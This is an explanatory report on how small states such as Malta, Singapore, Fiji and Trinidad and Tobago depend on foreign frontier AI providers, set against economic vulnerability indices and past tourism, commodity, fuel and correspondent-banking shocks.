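# Smaller economies' dependence on foreign frontier AI providers

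## What smaller economies buy from foreign AI providers

Most of the world's governments and firms get their most capable artificial intelligence from abroad. Building a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, takes billions of dollars' worth of chips, data and engineers (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, Tony Blair Institute, 2026). In practice, only firms in the United States and China make these models, and these providers sell access to everyone else. Germany and Japan are also customers, but they are large enough to be worth courting. A smaller economy can neither build a frontier model nor influence a provider's prices, so it buys largely on the seller's terms.

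Small economies import most of what they use, so buying AI from abroad is not unusual. Malta has no car industry and does not suffer for it, since a driver who cannot get a Toyota can get a Renault. But an island that burns imported oil in its power stations would lose power within weeks if deliveries stopped. Whether reliance on foreign AI is a concern depends on what exactly a country buys and how deeply its firms and ministries have adopted it.

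### How small is small

The Commonwealth, an association of 56 countries, most of them former British territories, counts 33 of its members as small states, usually because they have fewer than 1.5 million people. The World Bank uses the same threshold, but both make exceptions. According to senat.me's *The smallest states in the world*, eight of the 50 members of the Bank's Small States Forum have more than 1.5 million people. The definition in the Commonwealth's *Small States Matters* series includes Jamaica and Papua New Guinea, which has about ten million people, because they share many features of small states. The Forum of Small States, an informal group at the United Nations that Singapore set up in 1992, uses a much higher limit of about ten million people, and more than half of the UN's members belong to it.

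Countries that count as small by these cutoffs can have little else in common. Malta has a little over half a million people and belongs to the European Union, so EU law protects its buyers. Singapore has about six million people, is richer than nearly all of Europe, and counts as small only by the UN group's cutoff. Trinidad and Tobago, in the southern Caribbean, has about 1.4 million people and depends largely on oil and gas.

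Much of the writing on "AI sovereignty" concerns middle powers such as Britain, India and Japan rather than smaller economies. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Brookings Institution and a Brussels think tank, sorts countries by how many layers of the AI industry they lead in. Britain, India and Japan each lead in at least three. Singapore is classed as a specialist, strong in its people and institutions but heavily dependent on others for chips and computing power. Malta leads in none of the layers and appears only as part of the EU, which the report ranks beside the United States and China.

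A middle power also has something to trade. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo by Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance from a June 2026 workshop, considers a bargain in which Washington guarantees access to frontier models in return for safety commitments. The bargain looks most workable with countries that have something the United States wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy. The memo leaves open whether it could work for states without such assets. The argument that a country can bargain for secure access works for Britain but may therefore fail for Malta.

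### From chip to application

AI models run on compute, the industry's term for specialised chips and the data centres that house them. American firms, above all Nvidia, design most of the advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan make nearly all of them. Few smaller economies buy these chips in quantity, but US law affects those that do, because Washington claims the right to license the export of chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Access can come with political conditions. Song and colleagues describe how the United Arab Emirates got American compute by accepting export controls and limits on its work with China. Singapore, by contrast, deals with both the American and the Chinese side, partly to spread its risk.

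Smaller economies also buy computing power, which cloud companies rent out by the hour from their data centres. Only 32 countries host data centres specifically for AI, Song and colleagues report, and about three-quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States. The other countries rent, mostly from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, or from Chinese firms such as Alibaba and Huawei. Two legal systems then tend to apply at once. EU data law protects a Maltese company's files on a Microsoft server in Ireland, but Microsoft must also answer American warrants, which under the CLOUD Act of 2018 cover data that a US provider controls wherever the server is. Tanner and colleagues list foreign legal access to data, and foreign states' power to compel their companies to cooperate, among the reasons governments want their own systems.

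The models come from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Training a model happens once, at great expense. Running it, which engineers call inference, happens every time somebody asks it something, usually on the provider's machines or a cloud company's. The law of the producer state, the state whose firms make the model, matters most at this layer. In June 2026, for example, the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model, and foreign governments noticed. The provider's own terms of service also apply, subject to that law. The EU's AI Act gives Malta a partial counterweight, since it puts duties on any company that sells a general-purpose model in the Union. Singapore and Trinidad and Tobago have no bloc of that size to write rules for them.

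Finally, smaller economies buy applications, such as chatbots, writing aids, coding tools and the assistant on a bank's website. Local firms do sell these, and the buyer's own law has the most force here, for example on consumer protection or on how an agency may reach decisions about citizens. But buyers can infer little from a local brand about the technology underneath. A software company in Valletta, Malta, can sell a Maltese-language assistant to a Maltese insurer under Maltese law, and every answer may still come from a server run by an American company.

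### Four ways to get a model

The simplest purchase is a subscription, where the buyer pays a monthly fee per user for a finished product used through a browser or phone. On 28 May 2026, for example, Trinidad and Tobago's education ministry and its ministry for public administration and AI formally agreed to roll out ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and two Grammarly products, according to the broadcaster TTT's *Ministry Of Public Administration And Artifical Intelligence, And Ministry Of Education Partner* (2026). A subscription needs hardly any technical staff, which is a large part of the appeal for a small administration, but the provider decides which model users get, when a newer one replaces it, and which features the price includes.

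A firm that wants AI inside its own software uses a programming interface, or API. Its program sends text over the internet to the provider's servers and receives the answer. The provider charges by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word on average. Most providers' interfaces are similar, but switching still takes work because developers tune their instructions and tests to one model's behavior. They have to redo much of that work for another provider's model, or for the same provider's next version.

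Cloud companies also resell models. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models through its cloud, Amazon offers Anthropic's, and customers can often choose the region where the computing takes place. A ministry that already has a cloud contract can use these models without a new tender, and the choice of region may satisfy a rule that data stay within, say, the EU. The arrangement also adds a second foreign company that can change its terms. Song and colleagues are sceptical of the "sovereignty as a service" that technology firms now market on top of such arrangements, because a localised cloud with the right legal paperwork can look like control while making the buyer more dependent on the provider.

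The remaining route is to run the model oneself. Some developers publish a model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work, and anyone can download and keep a copy of such an open-weight model. No provider can then raise the price of that copy or switch it off. The UN Development Programme's *Open Models, Digital Sovereignty, and the Future of AI* (2026) presents this as a real option for Trinidad and Tobago's government. But the leading American providers don't release the weights of their strongest models, and the buyer needs compute and people to run whatever it downloads. In Fiji, for example, about 85% of the country is online, the International Science Council (2026) reports, but gaps in high-performance computing and secure data storage still hold it back.

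### How much smaller economies use AI

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) gives the widest comparison, the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in the quarter. The share was 63.4% in Singapore, second only to the United Arab Emirates and about twice the 31.3% in the United States. It was 24.0% in Jamaica, 7.7% in Papua New Guinea and 17.8% worldwide. By the second quarter, it had risen to 64.3% in Singapore and 18.8% worldwide, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

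Microsoft, itself a large seller of AI, estimates AI use from anonymised data on its own software, adjusted for which devices people own and how many people are online. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method and reports a strong link between use and national income. The figures are close to worthless for the smallest states. Malta, Fiji and Trinidad and Tobago are missing from the table, and the only sovereign states in it with fewer than 1.5 million people are Guyana and Suriname. Both have the same figures as Venezuela and French Guiana in all three periods (8.3%, 9.0% and 10.3%), almost certainly because one regional estimate was entered four times.

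A survey by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 47% of people aged 16 to 74 in Malta used generative AI in 2025, close to the rates in Denmark and Estonia, which were among the highest in the EU. This figure is not comparable with Microsoft's 63.4% for Singapore, because the two methods evidently count different things. Eurostat puts Denmark at 48% for 2025, while Microsoft puts it at 28.7% for the second half of that year. If Malta resembles Denmark on both measures, its figure on Microsoft's scale would be closer to 30%, which is still heavy use but less than half of Singapore's rate.

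Income explains much of the variation in use between countries. Anthropic found that a 1% higher income per person went with about 0.7% more use of its Claude model relative to the working-age population, and that some small, technologically advanced countries had the highest use on this measure. In its September 2025 data, Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as its population would predict. An interruption today would therefore hurt rich small economies most and have little effect on Papua New Guinea.

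Less is known about what people do with the tools. In the EU, 25.1% of people used generative AI for personal purposes, 15.1% for work and 9.4% for formal education, according to the Eurostat release in BCCCI's *32.7% of EU people used generative AI tools in 2025*. These groups overlap. Maltese firms are only slightly ahead of the European average. In 2025, 21.5% of those with ten or more employees used AI, against 19.9% across the EU, according to the Eurostat figures in Inzonex's *AI & industrial efficiency in Malta*. Ireland's Central Statistics Office reports that 75% of them pay for cloud services such as email and storage. Neither percentage separates foreign suppliers from local ones. Frontier models need no such breakdown because they all come from abroad, even when a local company bills for them.

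AI for public services matters most for dependence, but the evidence on it is patchy. *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (Castro, 2026) presents a Google-sponsored survey of 3,335 officials in ten countries, only 18% of whom thought their government used AI effectively. Singapore is the only smaller economy in the sample. Public First, which conducted the survey, puts it among the advanced adopters, with standard tools, clear permission to use them and AI well embedded in everyday work. Trinidad and Tobago has a national assistant, Anansi, that answers questions about every ministry and agency on the government's ttconnect service. Tonga is planning AI tools that would let citizens deal with the state in their own language, according to UNDP's *The Pacific's Stake in Shaping AI's Future*.

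Governments cannot see some of this use. Fiji Sun's *90% of Pacific workers use unsanctioned AI tools, expert warns* (2026) reports that Alex Teh, a New Zealand cybersecurity specialist, claimed at an August 2026 workshop in Suva, Fiji, that more than 80% of Pacific workers use AI daily and that 90% use tools their employers have not approved. The first figure is very hard to reconcile with Microsoft's 7.7% for Papua New Guinea, even allowing for the difference between office workers and the whole population, and no published survey supports it. Better data may come from Standards Australia's *Responsible Adoption of AI in the Pacific*, which is due to assess the AI readiness of six island governments by March 2027. The unapproved use Teh described is still plausible, and it means that a ministry may rely on a foreign chatbot without having bought one.

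### Purchases that are hard to undo

Song and colleagues think the greater danger for most countries is using too little AI. They argue that a state keeps its sovereignty by having real choices among suppliers, and becomes weaker if it shuts out the best systems in the name of independence. Shareef, who ran government technology in the Maldives and later served as a minister there, agrees in *The real test of AI governance isn't in Brussels* that sovereignty means having options, but objects that small states often have none. In Shareef's account, a small state that wants a digital identity system may find two credible vendors where a large one finds twenty. Its contract is worth very little to the seller, and its data is already stored in a foreign cloud that it cannot leave without breaking a service people need. The data protection authority responsible for oversight may have between one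 and five technical staff.

Shareef's examples are specific to government, so they have little relevance to a Maltese student with a chatbot subscription, but they apply directly to what Trinidad and Tobago is now doing. Officials there seem aware of this. In UNDP's *Small States, Big Signals* (2026), Trinidadian participants single out procurement as the tool they can use immediately, because a government can write its demands into the contract before a system is installed, without waiting for an AI law.

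A buyer's dependence also varies with whether its task needs a frontier model, a distinction the Stanford memo calls critical and often unresolved. Older or smaller models may be good enough for a service like Anansi, which mostly has to find the right form and explain it, and such models are easier to replace. A teacher in Port of Spain who loses access to ChatGPT can switch to a rival within a day, though without her old chats. A ministry that has built one company's model into the system that decides who receives a benefit has to test a replacement and perhaps hold a new tender. In the meantime it has to process claims by hand, and it may no longer employ the clerks who did that work.

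## Economic vulnerability and resilience in small states

Economists were debating how exposed small countries are to events abroad long before frontier AI existed. At a University of Malta conference in May 1985, one speaker showed a chart on which small states had higher average income per person than larger ones, and concluded that there was little need to worry about them. Briguglio and Moncada (2022), in *Small States and the Vulnerability Resilience Framework*, say that talk gave rise to the idea that a small state can be relatively rich and still be vulnerable. Malta earned more per person than India, but it depended on foreign demand and imported most of its oil, wood, textiles and metal. Lino Briguglio, an economist at the university, went on to build an index of that exposure, and small island states have used the idea since the 1990s to argue for international support.

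Briguglio defines economic vulnerability as exposure to outside shocks that comes from permanent or nearly permanent features of an economy, such as a small home market or a lack of oil. Resilience is the ability to withstand or recover from a shock, and Briguglio ties it to policy. Public debt therefore belongs under resilience, because governments can increase or reduce it.

In *A Vulnerability and Resilience Framework for Small States*, Briguglio argues for measuring the causes of vulnerability rather than its symptoms. A country's export earnings may swing because world demand changed or because its government made mistakes. A well-run country may have stable earnings and be just as exposed to shifts in demand.

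Singapore, the standard case, is very rich despite having a tiny home market and few natural resources. In 2004 Briguglio called this the "Singapore paradox" and attributed it to good policy. On this view, a country's risk of harm is its vulnerability minus its resilience, so a very exposed country can do well if it is governed well enough.

### How the Malta index works

The 2022 version of the index has four components:

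- **Trade openness:** the average of exports and imports as a share of GDP.
- **Export concentration:** the share of all exports that comes from the three largest categories. Briguglio counts services as well as goods, since an index of goods alone would miss tourism and banking.
- **Dependence on strategic imports:** food and fuel imports as a share of GDP. People can't cut back much on these when prices rise or incomes fall.
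- **Proneness to disasters:** total damage over four decades relative to GDP.

The components of the economic vulnerability index have changed over the years. Briguglio and Galea (2003), in *Updating and augmenting the economic vulnerability index*, left out disasters, counted only food as a strategic import, and added transport costs as a measure of remoteness.

Percentages of GDP and percentages of exports have different ranges, so the authors first put every component on the same scale:

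score = (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

The country with the lowest value in the world scores 0 and the one with the highest scores 1. If openness runs from 15% to 115%, a country at 65% scores 0.5. The index is the unweighted average of the four scores. Briguglio and Moncada evidently rescale that average to run from 0 to 1 as well, since Uzbekistan scores exactly 0 and the Maldives exactly 1.

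Small countries score higher in every version of the economic vulnerability index. In Briguglio and Galea's data, the 17 countries with under a million people averaged 0.492, and the four with over 200 million averaged 0.089. For 2022, Briguglio and Moncada scored 177 countries and added a separate resilience index, which gives equal weight to economic, political, social and environmental governance. Its measures include public debt, the rule of law, schooling, life expectancy and safe drinking water.

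Countries fall into four groups, divided at 0.5 on both indices. Singapore and Malta are "self-made", meaning exposed but resilient. Exposed countries with weak resilience are the "worst case". Large rich countries are mostly in the "best case" group, and large poor ones are mostly "prodigal sons", sheltered by size but badly governed. Of the 33 small island developing states covered, 14 are self-made and 13 are worst cases. The other six have low vulnerability scores, mostly because they trade little. Trinidad and Tobago counts as a worst case, with 0.522 on vulnerability and 0.475 on resilience, but its label means very little because lowering the first score or raising the second by 0.03 would move it to another group.

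### Two United Nations indices

The UN's Committee for Development Policy, a group of expert advisers, uses its own vulnerability index to help decide which countries count as "least developed". An older version had eight indicators, according to WordDisk's *Economic Vulnerability Index*:

- population size
- remoteness
- concentration of goods exports
- the share of farming, forestry and fishing in GDP
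- homelessness after natural disasters
- instability of farm output
- instability of exports
- the share of people living on low-lying coasts

None of these indicators covers imports. The United Nations' *EVI indicators* page justifies using population as a stand-in for exposure to many kinds of shock. Small states therefore scored as more vulnerable partly by definition, so their scores aren't independent evidence that smallness is dangerous.

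Many small islands have incomes per person too high to qualify for cheap development loans, and since the 1990s they had asked for a measure that also showed their exposure. The newer index, the Multidimensional Vulnerability Index (MVI), came out of that complaint. Free Malaysia Today's *UN launches new way to measure nations' economic vulnerability* (2024) reports that the General Assembly adopted it by consensus in August 2024. The final report of the United Nations' *High level panel on the development of a Multidimensional Vulnerability Index* (2024) describes its design. The index covers 142 developing countries and excludes Malta.

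The Multidimensional Vulnerability Index (MVI) has 26 indicators in two halves. The first half, structural vulnerability, covers economic, environmental and social shocks. The economic indicators are export concentration, the instability of export revenue over 20 years, and food and fuel imports relative to household and government consumption spending, averaged over five years. The environmental and social indicators include storm damage, low-lying coasts, epidemics, and violence in neighbouring countries. The second half, lack of structural resilience, includes remoteness, small population, scarce water and farmland, child mortality and years of schooling.

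The panel also rescales each indicator between the lowest and highest country values, after capping extreme values, but it combines the scores by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root. A country that scores 0 for drylands and 100 for low coasts gets about 71 this way, compared with 50 from an ordinary average. The panel chose this method because being safe from drought doesn't protect a country from flooding.

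Small island states average 56.6 on the UN panel's Multidimensional Vulnerability Index (MVI), and 70% of them score above the median. The average for all developing countries is 52.9, a modest gap of less than half a standard deviation. Individual small economies score very differently on the MVI and on Briguglio and Moncada's index, as these scores show.

| | Malta index: vulnerability (0 to 1) | Malta index: resilience (0 to 1) | MVI: structural vulnerability (0 to 100) | MVI: lack of structural resilience (0 to 100) | MVI: overall |
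|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 0.873 | 0.928 | 39.8 | 62.5 | 52.4 |
| Malta | 0.797 | 0.816 | – | – | – |
| Fiji | 0.791 | 0.361 | 50.2 | 53.2 | 51.7 |
| Jamaica | 0.772 | 0.445 | 48.1 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| Trinidad and Tobago | 0.522 | 0.475 | 47.7 | 52.7 | 50.3 |
| Papua New Guinea | 0.464 | 0.224 | 26.6 | 61.0 | 47.1 |
| Maldives | 1.000 | 0.410 | 70.4 | 74.0 | 72.2 |

Whether Singapore counts as exposed or resilient depends on the index and how it defines those terms. On the Malta index, it is highly exposed and very resilient. On the MVI, it is less exposed than the average developing country (39.8 against 49.2) and less resilient (62.5 against 55.8, where a higher score means less resilience). The results differ because the MVI does not count trade openness and because the two indices define resilience differently. Briguglio uses the word to mean good policy, which the UN panel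 deliberately leaves out because it wants to measure only what a country can't control. The panel instead counts inherited conditions such as farmland per person, on which Singapore has the worst possible score.

### Objections and replies

The oldest objection to the vulnerability argument dates from the 1985 conference, and Briguglio's chapter recounts several versions of it. Armstrong and Read pointed out that small states are richer on average and that the original vulnerability index rose with income, so vulnerability could hardly be a handicap. Easterly and Kraay thought small states should get the same policy advice as everyone else. Baldacchino and Bertram suspected that talk of vulnerability served mainly to win aid.

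Briguglio replies that exposure was never meant to predict poverty, and that the critics seem to assume smallness by itself pushes governments into good policy. The 13 island states in the worst-case group are fair evidence that it doesn't. Volatility also does harm in itself. Cordina, an economist Briguglio cites, argues that a good year does not make up for an equally bad one, and a slump can leave people out of work long after growth returns.

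The evidence that resilience explains why some exposed countries are rich is weaker. Briguglio and Moncada find that their resilience index rises clearly with income per person. But the index includes schooling, long lives and clean water, which rich countries can afford, so income may explain resilience instead. Briguglio and Galea, who did not yet have a resilience index, used income per person in its place. Singapore then fell from 7th to 54th of 117 countries in their vulnerability ranking, but this reflects Singapore's wealth without explaining it.

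Openness is the most disputed component. Guillaumont, who worked on rival indices, objected that it depends on policy and reflects competitive strength. The UN panel dropped it because the evidence that open countries suffer more from global shocks was inconsistent. Briguglio answers that a country with a small market must export, and one with few resources must import, whatever its government prefers. Trade can make such a country richer and still expose it to decisions made elsewhere. Briguglio claims only to measure exposure, and for that purpose the argument seems right. The panel's doubts still apply to whether exposure does harm.

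Equal weighting implies that export concentration matters exactly as much as disasters, which nobody has shown. Briguglio and Galea tried giving openness 40% and the other three components 20% each, and the results barely changed. According to the United Nations' *Summary of Panel Decisions Following Consultations with Member States*, the UN panel considered unequal weights when some governments proposed them, but found no evidence-based way to choose them. Equal weights are easy to defend in a negotiation, but they are still a choice. The choice of components probably matters more than the weights, as Singapore's two sets of scores suggest.

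Some critics doubt that a single number is very useful. Briguglio, in *Resilience Building in Vulnerable Small States*, cites a review in which seven of eight indices found small countries more vulnerable, but also a warning that a country's rank can differ a lot between indices. Scores on the Multidimensional Vulnerability Index (MVI) cluster so tightly around the middle that the panel itself advises against using a cut-off to decide who gets aid. The index omits debt because the data are poor, although many governments wanted it included. According to a UK government analysis, countries fought over the weights because any change in funding creates winners and losers, and use of the MVI remains voluntary. Small islands are also dissatisfied, and Perry World House's *AOSIS Reforming the Multidimensional Vulnerability Index for Small Island Developing States* (2026) argues that the index should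 better reflect their situation.

The panel responds by adding a detailed profile that each country writes for itself. SDG Action's *Assessing vulnerability to prevent crises* explains that a profile can also include weaknesses caused by current policy. The indices show reasonably well that small islands as a group are more exposed than their incomes suggest, but they are poor at ranking two similar countries. The separate components are more useful to a government than the total because they identify specific problems it can act on, such as its fuel bill.

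### Adding AI to the index

Neither UN index has an indicator for digital technology. The MVI panel considered communications infrastructure but left it out for lack of data. Dependence on foreign AI would still fit Briguglio's scheme fairly well. A smaller economy's inability to build a frontier model is a lasting feature, like having no oil, and belongs under vulnerability. How much its ministries rely on one company's model, and whether they keep an alternative ready, depend on policy and belong under resilience. AI counts as a strategic import only in uses that a buyer can't cut back when money is short, such as a ministry's benefits system.

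This example shows how a vulnerability score changes when AI is counted as a strategic import alongside food and fuel. It uses the Malta index, but measures strategic imports by the UN's method and omits the final rescaling. All the numbers are invented, including the world's lowest and highest values. An island of one million people has a GDP of $10 billion and final consumption of $8 billion. Each year it imports $800 million of food and $800 million of fuel, together 20% of consumption. It also pays foreign companies $40 million a year for AI, about the price of 133,000 subscriptions at $25 a month. Adding this 0.5% raises strategic imports to 20.5% of consumption. The trade figures already include the AI payments.

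| Component | Island's value | World range | Score without AI | Score with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade openness, % of GDP | 65 | 15 to 115 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Export concentration, % of exports | 80 | 40 to 90 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Strategic imports, % of final consumption | 20 (20.5 with AI) | 2 to 42 | 0.450 | 0.463 |
| Disaster damage, % of GDP a year | 1 | 0 to 4 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| **Average** | | | **0.500** | **0.503** |

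AI spending changes the island's score by 0.003, a negligible amount, and even that overstates the effect. If the countries at the top and bottom of the range also spent 0.5% of consumption on AI, the range would become 2.5% to 42.5% and the island's score would not change. The UN measure also averages over five years, so a bill that grew from nothing to $40 million in that time would count for much less.

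An index-builder could instead make AI a fifth component. If the island spends a larger share of its consumption on AI than any other country, it scores 1 on that component and its total rises from 0.50 to 0.60, even though its AI bill is still $40 million. Rescaling stretches any range to run from 0 to 1, even one between almost nothing and half a percent, so the decision to list AI separately affects the score far more than anything the island does.

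Spending share does measure exposure to price changes well. If AI prices doubled and the island kept buying as much as before, it would pay $40 million more, the same as for a 5% rise in the price of fuel. The UN panel's heading for its food and fuel indicator is exposure to changes in strategic import prices. AI adds little to that exposure, so its small spending share is accurate for this purpose.

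Spending on foreign AI as a share of GDP understates the damage from losing access. Suppose an island with a GDP of $10 billion spends $40 million a year on foreign AI, and offices producing a tenth of its GDP run on one company's model. If the company cuts them off and their output falls by a fifth for the three months they need to switch, the island loses $50 million, while the AI it would have bought in those months costs only $10 million. If the offices could switch in a week, the loss would be under $4 million. The annual bill is the same in both cases, so it is a poor guide to how much work would stop without the AI. The share is also the same whether the island spends its $40 million on student subscriptions or on a benefits system built on a single model.

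Food researchers face a similar problem because a cheap staple can supply much of a poor country's diet. *Assessing the vulnerability of national food security to international food price shocks* proposes an index that weights 15 staples by the calories they provide and also accounts for how much of each a country imports and how many of its people already lack secure access to food. A comparable index for AI would weight each use by how much work depends on it and how long it would take to replace. The Microsoft and Eurostat surveys only count users, so they don't provide this information.

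## What commodity, tourism and banking shocks show

Vulnerability indices rank countries by exposure, but they don't describe how a shock spreads. Small economies have had many shocks in recent years, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which reviews most member countries' economies every year, has documented many of them.

### Lost tourists in 2020

The Maldives received 1.7 million tourists in 2019, its best year until then, according to MFR's *Economic outlook 2022*, a Maldivian government review. On 27 March 2020 the government closed the borders for the first time in the country's history, according to the World Bank's *A Digital Dawn* (2021), and no tourists came from April to June. Tourism was the main source of growth, jobs and public revenue, so resort workers and the treasury lost income at the same time. The IMF (2021) found that GDP fell by 32% over the year.

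Fiji was somewhat less dependent on visitors because it had a second large source of foreign money, remittances from Fijians abroad. The Reserve Bank of Fiji (2020) put tourism at around 35% of GDP. Arrivals fell by 83.5% in 2020, according to the IMF's *February 2021 Tourism Tracker* (2021). Hotels laid off staff, households spent less, and tax receipts dropped. The most direct effect was on foreign trade, because Fiji uses tourist spending to pay for imported goods. According to the IMF's *Republic of Fiji 2021 Article IV Consultation* (2021), a services surplus of 14.9% of GDP covered more than half of a goods deficit of 25.2% in 2019. In 2020, services ran a deficit of 1.7%, and the goods deficit shrank to 14.7% because the country was poorer, had far fewer tourists to supply, and imported less.

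Fiji's GDP fell by an estimated 15.7% in 2020, less than the 21.7% its central bank had feared. Government debt rose from 48.9% to 70.8% of GDP that year. About half of the rise was new borrowing, and the rest came from the fall in GDP, which made existing debt a larger share of the economy.

Recovery depended mostly on when the borders opened. The Maldives reopened on 15 July 2020, vaccinated quickly and attracted 1.3 million visitors in 2021, about three-quarters of the 2019 number. India and Russia became its largest markets that year and made up for the loss of Chinese tourists, according to a World Bank blog post. Fiji had a severe outbreak of the Delta variant and stayed closed to most visitors until 1 December 2021, more than 16 months longer than the Maldives. Vaccines donated by Australia and New Zealand made reopening possible. The economy then grew by 19.8% in 2022 and 7.5% in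 2023, according to the IMF's *Fiji 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025).

Fiji's rebound was fast because the hotels and airports were still there, but it was uneven. Sectors that make up about 30% of the economy were still producing less in 2024 than before the pandemic, emigration had left employers short of workers, and public debt was still close to 80% of GDP. Small states in general took longer to recover than other developing countries. Their output fell by about 11% in 2020, seven times as much as in those countries, and was due to regain its 2019 level only in 2023, two years later than theirs, according to the UK government's *Small Island Developing States* (2025).

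### Commodity prices

Brent crude, the international benchmark for oil, fell from about $110 a barrel in June 2014 to below $30 in January 2016. Trinidad and Tobago depends on oil, gas and chemicals made from gas, so lower prices cut both its export earnings and its government's revenue. The government reduced spending and drew on a fund of saved energy revenue, while importers struggled to get foreign currency. The economy shrank by more than 5% in 2016. Gas production was also falling, partly because fields were ageing, so it is hard to say how much of the recession lower prices caused. The fund softened the recession, but no other export industry was large enough to replace energy, and recovery was slow.

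A price swing can also help a small economy. Papua New Guinea exports liquefied natural gas, so the 2026 jump in energy prices should raise its government's revenue while hurting most of its neighbours, according to *Pacific Island Countries Are Highly Vulnerable to Oil Supply and Pricing*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

A second export industry can help an economy withstand a shock to the first. In the Maldives, farming and fishing output fell by 25.9% in 2024 after disruptions that included the closure of a major cannery. The economy still grew by 3.5% because tourism was doing well, and fish exports rose by 94% the next year, according to the World Bank's *Maldives* outlook from April 2026.

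### The 2026 fuel shock

The war between the United States, Israel and Iran disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the Gulf's main outlet for oil, and fuel prices rose sharply. Oil makes up 15 to 25% of goods imports in many Pacific countries, according to the World Bank's *Pacific economies must shift toward jobs and long term resilience* (2026). Diesel produces 80 to 90% of the region's electricity, according to a World Bank report quoted by Selby, a journalist at RNZ Pacific. Higher oil prices therefore raise the cost of power and shipping, which raises the price of nearly everything in the shops.

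In *Fueling Vulnerability*, Bruno (2026) warns that higher fuel prices could cut GDP in Pacific island economies by several percentage points. In *Social protection steps up*, Doyle (2026) calls the price spike the most disruptive economic shock since the pandemic and reports that children missed school and meals because of it.

Output barely moved, however. In October 2026 the IMF cut its growth forecast for the Pacific islands by 0.2 points to 2.6%, according to PINA's *Pacific Islands hit hardest by food and fuel shock, IMF says* (2026), a regional news report. An IMF official attributed the small effect to strong tourism, remittances, donor money and government support. Doyle describes governments helping households through their welfare systems rather than fuel subsidies, and the World Bank also favours targeted aid because broad subsidies drain small budgets.

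The modest downgrade also reflects what GDP measures. An island that pays twice as much for the same diesel can produce as much as before, so its real GDP does not fall even though its people become poorer. Growth figures therefore understate the harm from an import price shock.

The Maldives had no such cushion, because the war kept tourists away as well. In April the World Bank expected growth to fall from 5.7% in 2025 to 0.7% in 2026. It also expected the current account deficit, the gap between what the country earns and spends abroad, to widen from 7.4% to 21.3% of GDP. At the end of 2025 official reserves covered only 2.3 months of imports. An IMF team that visited in June expected growth of around 1%, according to Corporate Maldives' *IMF Calls for Fiscal Reforms as Maldives Faces Weaker Growth*.

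### Banks that stopped serving small states

A bank in Belize needs an account at a larger foreign bank, called its correspondent, to send dollars to a supplier in Miami. Import payments, tourists' card purchases and money sent home by relatives all depend on these accounts. After the 2008 financial crisis, many large banks began to close them.

*Loss of Correspondent Banking Relationships in the Caribbean*, an IMF working paper (Alleyne, Bouhga-Hagbe et al., 2017), attributes the closures to business decisions under new rules. Regulators in rich countries, especially the United States, were enforcing laws against money laundering more aggressively and imposing large fines. Tax agreements and sanctions added more checks. Interest rates were low, so the accounts earned little. ECLAC, the UN's economic commission for Latin America and the Caribbean, also concludes that the banks judged the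 cost of managing the risk to be greater than the profit.

In a 2016 survey by the Caribbean Association of Banks, 58% of responding banks had lost at least one correspondent bank. But in an IMF survey of 14 countries that year, only five had fewer correspondent accounts in total than five years earlier. The IMF's *Withdrawal of Correspondent Banks Poses Significant Risk to Caribbean* (2016) reports that Belize lost more than two-thirds of its accounts, most of them between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that the affected banks held over half of the banking system's assets. Small locally owned banks suffered most. Subsidiaries of big Canadian banks seem to have been unaffected because they could use their parents' connections.

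IMF economists simulated how losing correspondent banks could affect Belize. If the country lost 10% of its cross-border payments, growth would be about one percentage point lower each year. If it lost 70%, growth would be up to 5.3 points lower, and exports and imports would each fall by roughly a quarter of GDP. The larger loss never happened, and most countries in an IMF survey rated the actual damage to their economies as low or moderate, because banks had other correspondents or found new ones.

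Some of the replacement correspondent banks were smaller, lesser-known banks in the United States, Europe or Asia, and they often restricted what they would handle. In the Eastern Caribbean, correspondents sometimes doubled or tripled their fees, and local banks passed some of the increase on to customers. To protect their remaining correspondent accounts, local banks also dropped customers who might worry a correspondent. Banks in Belize stopped making international transfers for credit unions, and a bank in the Bahamas lost its Western Union business.

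Alleyne and colleagues found no clear link between how well a Caribbean country met international anti-money-laundering standards and how many accounts its banks lost. The big banks seem to have judged each relationship separately. This is discouraging for governments that hope to keep foreign suppliers by passing the right laws, although the sample was small and some ratings used an outdated standard.

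In the Pacific, banks closed the accounts of money-transfer companies, according to *Challenges in Correspondent Banking in the Small States of the Pacific*, a 2017 IMF paper. This is serious for Tonga, where remittances equal about half of GDP. *The Trend Of "De-Risking" In International Finance*, a K4D research review, reports that some banks in small island states now have one correspondent bank in a major economy, or none. The loss of banking access has lasted longer than any of the other shocks. Caribbean access to correspondent banks was still shrinking a decade after the World Bank first studied it, according to NevisPages' *Banked but for how long*.

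### Exports and inputs

Losing an AI provider would harm an economy differently from losing tourists. In 2020 Fiji's hotels could still operate but had no guests, and the country lost the foreign currency it needed for imports, so loans and grants were the right emergency help. If an AI provider cut off Fiji's offices, they would still have customers and the country would save the subscription fees, but the offices would get less done until they had a replacement. Foreign currency would help only if there were another model to buy.

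Fuel is a closer comparison because, like AI, it is an input. A rise in AI prices would work like the 2026 oil shock, in that users would pay more for much the same work, but the scale would be far smaller. The invented island in the previous section spends 0.4% of GDP on foreign AI, while petroleum imports cost Pacific countries roughly 6 to 18% of GDP, according to the World Bank report that Selby quotes. A cut-off of AI services would be more like a fuel shortage than a price rise.

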